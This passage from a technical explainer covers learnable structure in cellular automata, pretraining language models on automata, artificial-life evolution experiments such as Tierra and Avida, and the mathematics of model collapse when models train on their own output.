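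The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, so the amount of computation does not determine how much there is to learn. Finzi and colleagues advise people generating synthetic data to avoid procedures that are quick and simple to reverse. That advice would exclude rule 15 but allow rule 30, which they believe is hard to reverse and which gave the models nothing to learn.

A follow-up experiment tested whether the structure in rule 54 depends on the observer's limits. Some models had to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly, and others wrote out an intermediate row every four steps. Up to a certain level of computing power, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity grew as the models learned more about the moving patterns. Above that level, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because those models had learned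 the rule itself and applied it. The patterns were worth learning only for an observer that couldn't simulate the automaton. Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be rare with natural data, since nobody could predict a newspaper article by simulating the physics of the world that produced it.

### Objects that do not appear in the rules

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. These rules refer only to cells and their neighbours, but people who watch the game soon talk about objects. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

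On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with a single glider, working out the state 400 steps later from the rules takes 400 million cell updates. Someone who knows about gliders can say at once that it will have moved 100 cells diagonally. On a crowded board, this observer also needs to know about other kinds of objects and how they collide. That knowledge takes far more space to write down than the rules but less time to use.

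Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence. They compare two observers, one with much more computing time than the other. When predicting a single step, both find about the same amount of structure, because both can apply the rule. The system is emergent if the gap between their epiplexities then grows without limit when they predict many steps ahead on ever larger boards. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

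A model can also learn procedures that the source of its data never used. A detective novelist picks the murderer first and then plants the clues, whereas a reader who wants to predict the murderer must reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this. A program drew up a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each other symbol, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The models saw the sequence and part of the table. They learned to use the visible part, and also to infer the hidden part from the sequence, which the program never had to do. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when the models saw all of it or none of it. This weakens the claim that a model trained on another system's output can at best become a copy of that system.

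### Training language models on automata

If automata contain learnable structure, some of it might help with other tasks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested this by training separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on selected elementary rules, one rule per copy. They then froze each network's inner layers and retrained only the input and output layers on puzzles and chess. Rules with complex, partly ordered behaviour, the class that includes rule 54, gave the best results on chess. Uniform and repetitive rules did worse on average, and so did some chaotic ones.

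In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 164 million tokens generated by neural cellular automata before the models' normal pretraining on text. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network replaces the table of rules. Theirs used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible values per cell. Each sequence came from a new, untrained network with random weights, so the language model had to infer an unfamiliar rule from the first few grids. The researchers kept only sequences that were still more than half their original size after compression with gzip.

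The table shows the perplexity of models with 1.6 billion weights after pretraining. A perplexity of 14 means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing evenly among 14 possible next tokens, so lower is better. One comparison group warmed up on sequences of nested brackets and another on web text, each with the same number of tokens.

| Pretraining text | No warm-up | Automata | Brackets | Web text |
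|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |
| Program code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

On web pages, the warm-up on automata lowered perplexity by 5.7%, or about 0.085 bits per token. A larger model with 3 billion weights, pretrained on 98 billion tokens, improved by 6% and needed 1.6 times fewer tokens to match the final perplexity of a model without the warm-up. The automata warm-up also worked better than one on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, almost ten times as much data. But for program code, a warm-up on brackets worked nearly as well, so not all of the benefit is specific to automata.

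The effect on benchmarks was smaller and less consistent. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the success rate within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the rate on the first attempt did not improve. Programming performance did not improve significantly.

These results are consistent with the data processing inequality, because random automata contain no information about English and the models learned no English from them. The models seem to have learned a general skill of inferring a rule from examples. Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network after the warm-up and found that resetting the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, removed most of the benefit. After the warm-up, the network also had 22 times as many attention units that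 find earlier occurrences of the current pattern as a network with random weights. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a separate project that uses simple algorithms as well as automata, likewise reports benefits for language, code and informal mathematics that persist after further training.

The experiment is limited evidence about closed loops because it covers a single generation, the warm-up was followed by a very large amount of human text, and people chose the generator and tested its settings against human text. The best setting also depended on the type of text. The least compressible automata helped most with web text, and moderately compressible ones helped most with code. With ten or fifteen values per cell, the benefit peaked at an intermediate amount of automaton data. Only with two values per cell did it keep growing over the range tested.

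### When a closed system must repeat itself

A closed deterministic system with a fixed amount of memory must eventually repeat itself. With n bits of memory, it has 2ⁿ possible states, so within 2ⁿ steps it must return to a state it has already been in. Because the same state always leads to the same next state, the system then repeats the same cycle forever. For a training loop, the state includes the model's weights, all stored text and code, and the current position of the random number generator.

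| Memory | Possible states | Time to visit them all at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 300 bits | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years |

A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits in its weights alone, so the number of possible states of those weights has about 4.8 billion digits.

In principle, a closed deterministic loop of fixed size cannot be open-ended over every time horizon in the sense of Hughes and colleagues, because it eventually repeats, and an observer with enough memory to record a full cycle could predict everything after it. The limit rises if the loop can keep adding memory, for example by storing everything it produces. With true randomness, the loop may never settle into an exact cycle, but a system with a fixed memory of n bits still has only 2ⁿ states.

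This limit rarely matters, because loops run out of new things much earlier for other reasons. Rule 15 on a ring of 64 cells returns to its starting row within 64 steps, although the bound would allow 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Even a source that never repeats gives diminishing returns. Finzi and colleagues combined their loss-curve estimate with published measurements of how loss falls as language models train on more text. With unlimited computing power, a dataset's epiplexity would grow in proportion to its size raised to the power 1 − β, where β is about 0.285 for language. Ten times as much text of the same kind would therefore contain about 5.2 times as much structure.

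### Structure without a use

Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can extract from data, regardless of what that structure is about. A model that has learned how the patterns in rule 54 collide has learned real structure, but this may not help it with medicine or law. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

They do find some connection between the two. In one experiment, they trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one listing the moves before the final position and the other giving the final position first. The position-first format is harder to predict because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position, and it had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, models from both formats solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first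 models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

Some researchers already use epiplexity to guide data generation. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a generator that earns a reward when its data reduce a learner's loss on stored examples from earlier training. In a loop like this, epiplexity would have to distinguish between successive versions of the same generator. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which describes a search for programs that generate useful pretraining data, suggests that it may do this poorly. Across programs from various sources, higher epiplexity was associated with lower perplexity on Wikipedia text after further training, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Epiplexity was a poor guide within a single search, however. In two of three searches, the program kept after the fifth round had higher epiplexity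 than the final one, even though the final programs led to better predictions of real text.

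## What evolution has produced inside computers

A cellular automaton can produce structure worth learning, but unlike evolution, it doesn't select which structures persist and serve as the basis for later ones. When programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory or computing time, the versions that copy themselves best become common, and later changes build on them. Researchers have run such programs for more than three decades, and these experiments are the most direct test of whether simple rules can keep producing new things.

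### A machine that carries its own description

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. If the machine works from a blueprint, its offspring need the blueprint too. But a blueprint that included a picture of itself would have to include a picture of that picture, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution was to use the description twice. A constructor, A, reads a description and builds whatever it describes. A copier, B, duplicates the description without interpreting it. If d(X) is the description of machine X, then a machine A + B that carries d(A + B) first builds another A + B and then gives it a copy of d(A + B), so the new machine can do the same.

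The design also allows complexity to grow. Suppose the machine has an extra part, D, that plays no role in reproduction. If a copying error changes the description of D into one of a more complicated part, D′, the next machine built from that description is A + B + D′, and it passes the change on. A and B stay the same however complicated the extra part becomes.

Von Neumann's design shows that machines can in principle build more complicated machines, but not that they will. It runs in a cellular automaton with 29 possible states per cell, where almost any change breaks the machine. The machine is also very large. The first full implementation, which Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published in 1995 using 32 states, has a body of 6,329 cells and a description of 145,315 cells, and takes 63 billion steps to copy itself.

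### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray reduced this fragility by designing a programming language that tolerates mutation. The language runs on Tierra, a simulated computer described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). It has 32 instructions of five bits each, so flipping a bit always gives another valid instruction. Programs also refer to places in memory by pattern instead of by number. For example, a jump followed by the pattern 0001 goes to the nearest complementary pattern, 1110.

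Ray started Tierra with a single 80-instruction program in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory that long, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as a separate program. Tierra gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. When the memory is about 80% full, a "reaper" starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors.

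Variation in Tierra comes from random bit flips and from instructions that occasionally give slightly wrong results. Tierra flips about one bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed, and one in the copies for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray set no goal beyond survival and reproduction.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray shows how a single flipped bit can create one by changing the pattern 1100, which marks the start of the copying routine, into 1110, which marks the end of the program. The program then measures its own length as 45 and produces offspring that lack the copying routine. These offspring cannot reproduce alone, but they can use a neighbour's copying routine because Tierra prevents programs from writing over each other but not from running each other's code.

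Other ways of reproducing followed, none of which Ray had designed.

| Program | Length | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | copies itself and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| Later parasite | 51 | reproduces despite the host's resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | makes parasites that run its code copy it instead |
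| Social program | 61 | reproduces only beside similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | takes control as it passes between social programs |

Ray's longest Tierra runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, did not favour either short or long programs. Programs stayed about 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. Ray did not see programs in these communities become much longer or shorter after that. Two communities died out soon after their dominant programs reached 700 to 1,400 instructions, probably because of copying errors. At Tierra's usual error rates, an 80-instruction program has an error in roughly 3% to 8% of its copies, while a 1,000-instruction program averages between 0.4 and 1 error per copy.

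Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of its programs, however, and did not find that it grew.

### Complex functions in Avida

Avida, a later system, also starts with a hand-written program that can copy itself, but it rewards programs for useful calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test whether complex abilities evolve from simpler ones. Programs received extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, and a program must use it at least five times to perform EQU. Performing EQU made a program run 32 times faster, while the simplest functions only doubled its speed.

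| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they produced more distinct programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. The simpler functions therefore mattered as steps toward EQU, but no particular one was necessary.

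Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step on the line of descent. Of those steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The mutation just before EQU more than halved the program's fitness, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A process that accepted only immediate improvements could not have followed this route. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for the task, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

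This is good evidence that mutation and selection can build complicated mechanisms, but not that they do so without limit. Programs in the traced line performed all nine functions from step 306 onwards. After that, no functions were left to reward, so programs could gain only by copying themselves more efficiently.

### Self-copying programs from random strings

Tierra and Avida both begin with a program that can already reproduce. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random strings instead. Its main experiment used 131,072 strings of 64 bytes in a language with only ten instructions, so most byte values do nothing. In each round, the computer joins random pairs of strings, runs each pair as one 128-byte program, and splits it back into two strings. The instructions can overwrite the program while it runs, so both strings may change. There is no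 fitness function, and no strings enter or leave the population.

The researchers detected self-replicators by their effect on the whole population. They calculated the average information per byte from byte frequencies alone, then subtracted the compressed size per byte. Random bytes give about 8 − 8 = 0 bits. If copies of one string have filled the population, the byte frequencies might give 5 bits, but the copies compress to almost nothing, so the result is close to 5.

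Self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, or about a billion interactions per run if every string takes part in each epoch. One replicator read its own code forwards and wrote the copy backwards, which worked because the code was a palindrome. About half the runs still produced a takeover without random mutation and with a fixed sequence of pairings. Only 3 in 1,000 new random populations produced one within 128 epochs, so most replicators were probably not present at the start.

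Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *BFF*, a later study from the same Google team. They developed a test that detects a replicator even if it dies out before spreading. In a variant of the original system, the first replicator appeared after 2.5 million interactions on average, or 5 million programs tested. They then searched without any interaction, either by drawing new random strings or by repeatedly changing 1% of the bytes in existing ones.

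| Source of random bytes | Programs tested, new strings | Programs tested, 1% changes |
|---|---|---|
| All byte values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| Frequencies observed in the interacting system | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| Half instructions or the value 64, half other bytes | 94,000 | 990,000 |

A well-chosen random search therefore finds replicators faster than interaction does. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs by random search in the language Lisp, which makes the result less surprising. But the advantage depends on knowledge that the researchers supplied, such as the fact that the value 64 helps a program place its copy exactly one string away. When all byte values were equally likely, interaction was about six times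 faster than drawing new strings and almost 90 times faster than making small changes.

Interaction is still necessary for replicators to spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked operations that combined previously copied pieces into larger ones, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

The programming language also matters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found replicators in versions of Forth, but not in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write took up 60 of the 64 available bytes. When they placed one in the population, it often spread, so the difficulty was finding one.

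None of this shows that evolution continues indefinitely once replicators exist. Some populations kept several competing replicators for thousands of epochs. In another experiment, which used a single long memory, the replicators changed over time but stayed broadly similar.

### Worlds of neural networks

Some recent systems evolve neural networks instead of short programs. Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built *JaxLife* to try to evolve agents that could accumulate technology. The agents move around a landscape, eat, send messages and alter the ground. An agent with enough energy can reproduce by copying its network's weights with small random changes. Agents can also program robots in the landscape. The researchers prove that, on an unlimited map, suitably arranged robots could carry out any computation.

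In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents created diagonal strips of fertile land and travelled along them, while robots on the same strips helped produce food. Energy use rose sharply, then fell when the strips later broke up. In other runs, 32 agents produced no meaningful large-scale pattern, and 256 went through booms and crashes as they exhausted their food. The runs lasted 65,536 steps, and their results varied greatly with the starting conditions.

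In Petri Dish neural cellular automata, a design from 2025, several neural networks compete for space on a grid. Each network proposes changes to the cells around it. The system compares the networks' attack and defence values at each cell, then blends their proposals according to their relative strength. A network needs at least a 40% share to stay alive in a cell, so at most two can occupy it. The networks continue training during the simulation, which adjusts each one to gain territory.

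These worlds often freeze, turn into noise or end up with one network everywhere. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training that keeps reinforcing whichever pattern is already dominant. Its remedy is to run 30 worlds at once and select among them. A world scores well if it behaves differently from stored examples of past behaviour and looks different from the other current worlds. Every five rounds, copies of high-scoring worlds, with small changes to their weights and training settings, replace the lowest-scoring quarter.

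Over 500 rounds, this method produced spirals, moving clusters, and groups that sent out small copies of themselves. With the original fixed settings, the worlds turned into noise, while randomly chosen settings produced some regular cycles. Selection favoured faster learning and smaller batches of data, which made training more erratic and seems to have kept worlds from freezing. In worlds with seven networks, several coexisted throughout the measured runs.

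The evidence for unlimited novelty is weaker. A measure of complexity that is low for both uniform patterns and noise averaged 0.21, and Berdica and colleagues describe the worlds as settling into a stable state between order and chaos, which sustains complexity but doesn't increase it. The store of past behaviour also has a fixed size and drops its oldest entries, so an old behaviour can eventually count as new again. The pressure for novelty comes from a scoring program outside the worlds, which uses an image model trained on natural images.

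### Rules that depend on the system's own state

In all these systems, the basic rules of the world stay fixed. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, tested what happens when the rules change. They used elementary cellular automata and called one row of cells the organism. They counted an organism as open-ended if its sequence of states or rules ran for more than 2ʷ steps without repeating (the limit for w cells under a fixed rule) and no fixed elementary rule could produce its sequence of states. Unlike Hughes and colleagues' definition, this test does not depend on whether an observer can learn anything.

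In the state-dependent version, the organism's rule changes depending on the organism's cells, the current rule and a second row of cells called the environment. At each step, the program checks how often each three-cell pattern occurs in each row. If a pattern occurs in the organism and is at least as common there as in the environment, the program reverses the rule's output for that pattern. For example, reversing the output for 101 turns rule 30 (00011110) into rule 62 (00111110).

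In one other version, the rule depended only on an eight-cell environment, and in another it changed at random. The table gives the percentage of sampled cases that passed the test.

| Organism width | Environment only | Random changes | Own state, equal environment | Own state, environment 2.5 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.47 | 7.42 | 0.02 | 28.14 |
| 4 | 11.54 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 9.65 |
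| 5 | 10.43 | 2.76 | 3.41 | 8.64 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.0052 | 0.03 | 5.82 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.00047 | 1.06 | 5.34 |

Fixed rules score zero only because the test excludes them by definition. Among changing rules, state-dependent ones did worse than environment-driven ones at small widths but declined less as the organism grew. The main advantage of state-dependent rules is that they can use a larger environment without a new updating method. Adams and colleagues found no open-ended cases for random changes at a width of 8, or for environment-driven rules at widths of 8 and above.

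However, the scale is tiny. At a width of 7, an organism exceeds the time limit if it goes just over 128 steps without repeating. The limit on closed systems of fixed size still applies to the organism and its environment together.

### Why artificial worlds reach a plateau

Artificial worlds usually produce a burst of new forms early on, then repeat themselves, vary only slightly or collapse. One possible exception is a simulation called Geb. Lu and colleagues note that it was the first said to pass the activity-statistics test for unbounded evolution, although they consider it relatively simple. Researchers have proposed several causes for the plateau, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

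One explanation is that the worlds are too simple. Lu and colleagues argue that agents in earlier simulations could not have built advanced machines or discussed mathematics, however well they evolved, because their worlds did not allow it. Avida's list of nine functions is a clear example of such a limit. But JaxLife's results suggest that a richer world is not enough. Its robots could in principle compute anything, yet the evolved agents mostly used them to help grow food.

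A fixed encoding for organisms could also cause a plateau. The strings in Computational Life are always 64 bytes long, and JaxLife's networks cannot grow. The contrast between Forth and SUBLEQ shows that the encoding affects whether evolution starts, but it does little to explain why evolution later slows. Tierra is a partial counterexample, because its programs could grow and change how they copied themselves. They exceeded 23,000 instructions in one run that favoured large programs, but stayed between 400 and 800 in the long runs without that preference.

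Lack of computing power is harder to rule out, because a run that has plateaued may still change later. Stopping a Tierra run after a billion instructions could have missed the jump to longer programs. JaxLife also showed larger patterns with more agents. But the long-memory Forth experiment executed about 3 billion instructions per second, slightly more than Tierra's longest run executed in total, and its replicators stayed broadly similar. The two systems' instructions are not equivalent, but the comparison suggests that speed alone does not solve the problem.

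The best-supported explanation is that the worlds stop offering new niches, or new ways to survive and reproduce. In Tierra, hosts became a resource for parasites, and parasites became a resource for hyper-parasites. With mutation turned off, Ray started with 20 host populations of different lengths, and only 8 remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one parasite, 16 populations survived, including the parasite. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, which builds on the EQU experiment, also links evolution between interacting populations to more complex abilities. Similarly, movement in the Chromaria experiments varied more when creatures could respond to each other.

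New niches may not be enough to keep complexity growing. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) tested a world without a fitness function in which organisms could change their surroundings and so create niches for others. Evolutionary activity continued in 7 of 12 runs, but in a controlled comparison, complexity still plateaued with niche creation alone. Sharma reports preliminary evidence that structures begin to diversify when the system also protects newly formed species.

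## What happens when models train on unfiltered model output

In Tierra, programs that copied themselves badly died out. An unfiltered training loop has no such selection, so each model trains on everything the previous one wrote, including its mistakes. This usually causes model collapse, a loss of accuracy and diversity. Whether and how fast this happens depends on what else is in the training set.

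### A bell curve that trains on itself

The simplest model that can collapse is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only a mean μ and a variance σ². In each generation, a program draws n samples from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the samples. The fitted mean m is the average of the samples, and the fitted variance v is their average squared distance from m.

The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fit underestimates the spread. In symbols,

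Σ(xᵢ − m)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(m − μ)²

The first sum on the right averages nσ². The mean of n samples has a variance of σ²/n, so the last term averages σ². Dividing by n gives

E[v] = (1 − 1/n)σ²

After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With n = 100, it shrinks by 1% a generation, so about 37% is left after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500. Most runs lose more than this, because the average is pulled up by a few runs in which the variance grows. In the median run, about 13% is left after 100 generations.

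A standard correction divides by n − 1 instead of n, which makes the expected variance correct, but the curve still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors usually shrinks a number. Suppose the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5. After one of each, 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the variance remains, and after ten of each, less than 6% remains.

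Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the corrected variance also goes to zero with probability 1. They find that the time this takes is roughly proportional to n. With 100 samples, the corrected variance in a typical run falls to a little over a third of its initial value after about 100 generations. With a million samples, the same drop takes about a million generations. Finite sampling alone should therefore cause collapse only slowly in models that train on very large datasets.

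Each new fit also moves the mean by a random step whose variance is 1/n of the current variance, so the steps get smaller as the curve narrows. Without the correction, the expected squares of all the steps add up to exactly σ². The curve ends as a spike, typically about as far from the true mean as a single random draw from the original data.

### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose a model learns only how often each word occurs, then writes a text as long as the one it learned from. A word that occurred once has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the new text. If it doesn't, the next model, trained on that text, gives it a frequency of zero, and it can never come back. A word that occurred 100 times will almost certainly survive one generation, because its count has to drift down over many generations before it can reach zero.

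The table shows the chance that a word is still in use, calculated from a formula that Suresh and colleagues derive. The formula applies to words that make up a small part of a long text.

| Original count | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% | 18% |
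| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. Eventually only one word remains, and each word's chance of being the last one equals its original share of the text. Genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a population, follows the same math.

Unlike a model that only counts words, a real language model gives every token at least a small probability, so a lost word could in principle return. A model can also lose part of a category while the category itself seems intact. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real and generated small pictures of clothing, with noise added to some of the generated ones. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the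 final images as bags, but the share of highly typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference level. The noise had made typical bags less typical and caused the classifier to label other items as bags.

### The experiment that named model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, introduced the term. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which it settles on a narrow distribution that has little in common with the original. They attribute both to three kinds of error that build up over generations:

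- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. It is the only error in the two calculations above, and it vanishes as the number of samples grows.
- Functional expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks puts a lot of probability in the gap between them, however many samples it gets.
- Functional approximation error arises when the training procedure fails to find the best fit that the model could represent.

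The main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. After further training on Wikipedia articles, it had a perplexity of 34 on human-written test text. The researchers then had the model read each 64-token block of the training set and write the next 64 tokens, and they trained the next generation on this output. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

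By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Penalising repeated phrases roughly doubled the perplexity, so repetition was not the main cause of the decline.

Part of the narrowing probably came from generating text with beam search, which searches for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. OPT-125m is also tiny by current standards, and the worst results came when the researchers discarded all the human text, which developers do not have to do.

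### Replacing data and accumulating it

In a training loop, developers can either replace the earlier data, so that each generation trains only on the newest output, or accumulate data by adding the new output to everything they already have.

Estimating a mean shows the difference. Suppose every batch has the same size and the first batch is real. Each batch's average differs from the mean of the distribution it was drawn from by a random error with variance 1. If each new batch replaces the previous one, the errors add up, and the expected squared error after t generations is t. If the data accumulate, batch t makes up only 1/t of the pool, so it moves the mean by 1/t of its error and adds 1/t² to the expected squared error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

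| Generation | Replace | Accumulate | Accumulate, all batches real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.635 | 0.01 |
| Limit | none | 1.645 | 0 |

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) derives the limit of 1.645 with almost no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The share of real data in the pool keeps falling, to 1% after 100 equal batches, but the limit still holds because each new batch has less influence than the one before.

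Accumulation also preserves most of the variance. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that if a Gaussian loop starts with 100 real samples, its expected variance never drops below 98% of the true value, however much model output is added to the pool. In the loop that discarded its samples, expected variance fell to 37% of the true value after 100 generations.

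The same contrast appears when a model predicts one quantity from others. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that accumulating data keeps the test error below a fixed bound when linear models learn from their predecessors' predictions plus noise. *Context Collapse* (2026) adds that a linear model's parameters follow a random walk when data are replaced but settle when data accumulate. They generally don't settle on the true values, because later model output cannot correct the errors in the first real sample. Each generation also takes more compute to train than the last if it uses the whole accumulated pool.

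### How much fresh data a loop needs

To get closer to the truth, the loop needs new real data. Turgeman and Tirer study a pool that grows by a mixture of real samples and model output, with no labels to tell them apart, much as text from the web does. They prove that the fitted Gaussian converges to the true one exactly when this sum over all generations is infinite:

Σ (1 − α_t) × n_b(t) / N_(t+1) = ∞

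- t is the generation, starting from 1.
- n_b(t) is the number of samples that join the pool in generation t.
- N_(t+1) is the size of the pool after they have joined.
- α_t is the expected share of the new batch that comes from the current model, so 1 − α_t is the real share.

Each term in the sum is the new real data as a fraction of the whole pool. If the sum is infinite, the errors in the mean, the variances and the correlations all go to zero; otherwise, some error remains forever.

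If all batches are the same size, including the first real one, the pool contains t + 1 batches after generation t, so n_b(t)/N_(t+1) is 1/(t + 1). The table shows the running total for three ways of supplying real data.

| Real share of batch t | After 10 generations | After 1,000 | After a million | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.134 | infinite |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | 1.30 | 2.33 | 3.02 | infinite |
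| 1/t | 0.909 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |

If 1% of every batch is real data, the sum is 0.01 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows without bound, so the fit converges to the truth. The fit also converges if the real share falls as slowly as 1/log t, because the sum still grows without bound, though only about as fast as log log t.

When the real share falls as 1/t, each term is 1/(t(t + 1)), which equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1). Neighbouring terms cancel, so the sum never exceeds 1 and the fit does not converge. This happens even though the loop receives an unlimited number of real samples over time, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The real samples would be enough to recover the true distribution if someone could pick them out, but model output dilutes them too quickly in the mixed pool.

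The criterion describes what happens after infinitely many generations, which can be misleading in practice. In the table, the loop with 1% real data has by far the smallest total after a million generations, and its total would take about 10⁴³ generations to pass 1.

### Why the halfway point matters

The speed of convergence depends on whether more than half of each batch comes from the model. Suppose the pool's mean has error d and a fraction α of each new batch is model output. The expected error of the new batch is αd, because model output carries the error forward and real samples do not. With equal batches, adding the t-th batch reduces d by a fraction of about (1 − α)/t, so over many generations d² shrinks like 1/t raised to the power 2(1 − α). The squared error from random sampling shrinks like 1/t. When α is above one half, old errors shrink more slowly than sampling errors and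 therefore determine the speed of convergence.

| Model-written share of each batch | Pool growth needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

When model output makes up a large share of the training data, the error rises before it falls. In Turgeman and Tirer's example with 20 initial real samples and batches of 10, the squared error first rises by 25% when 90% of each batch is model output, and by 62% when 99% is. Recognising the real samples would help most when the share of model output is this high. In a pool of a million samples with 90% to 95% model output, perfect detection would help about as much as a thousandfold increase in the effective amount of real data.

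Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, on a standard set of small photographs. As long as each batch contained some fixed share of real images, every later generation did better than the first. When most of each batch was generated, however, the improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory does not predict. With only generated images, quality never improved, but the decline stayed bounded.

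They suggest their simple training method may be responsible. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) points to another possible cause. In a somewhat different loop, which mixes fresh real data with the current model's output, truncation error is enough to make the models drift from the real data. This error comes from cutting short the mathematical process that generates an image, so collecting more samples would not remove it.

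Amin and colleagues find the same change of speed at one half when estimating means, but they also show that a fixed share of real data is not always enough. They consider a program that learns to sort examples into two classes, using the rule that best fits all the labels so far. Suppose the first dataset lacks a rare kind of example, and the program guesses its label wrongly. In later rounds, some examples of this kind arrive with the correct label and others with the program's wrong guess. If more than half of the labels come from the program, there is a positive chance that the wrong ones stay in the majority forever. At 75%, a random walk that starts at zero, moves up for each wrong label and moves down for each correct one has a 50% chance of never returning to zero.

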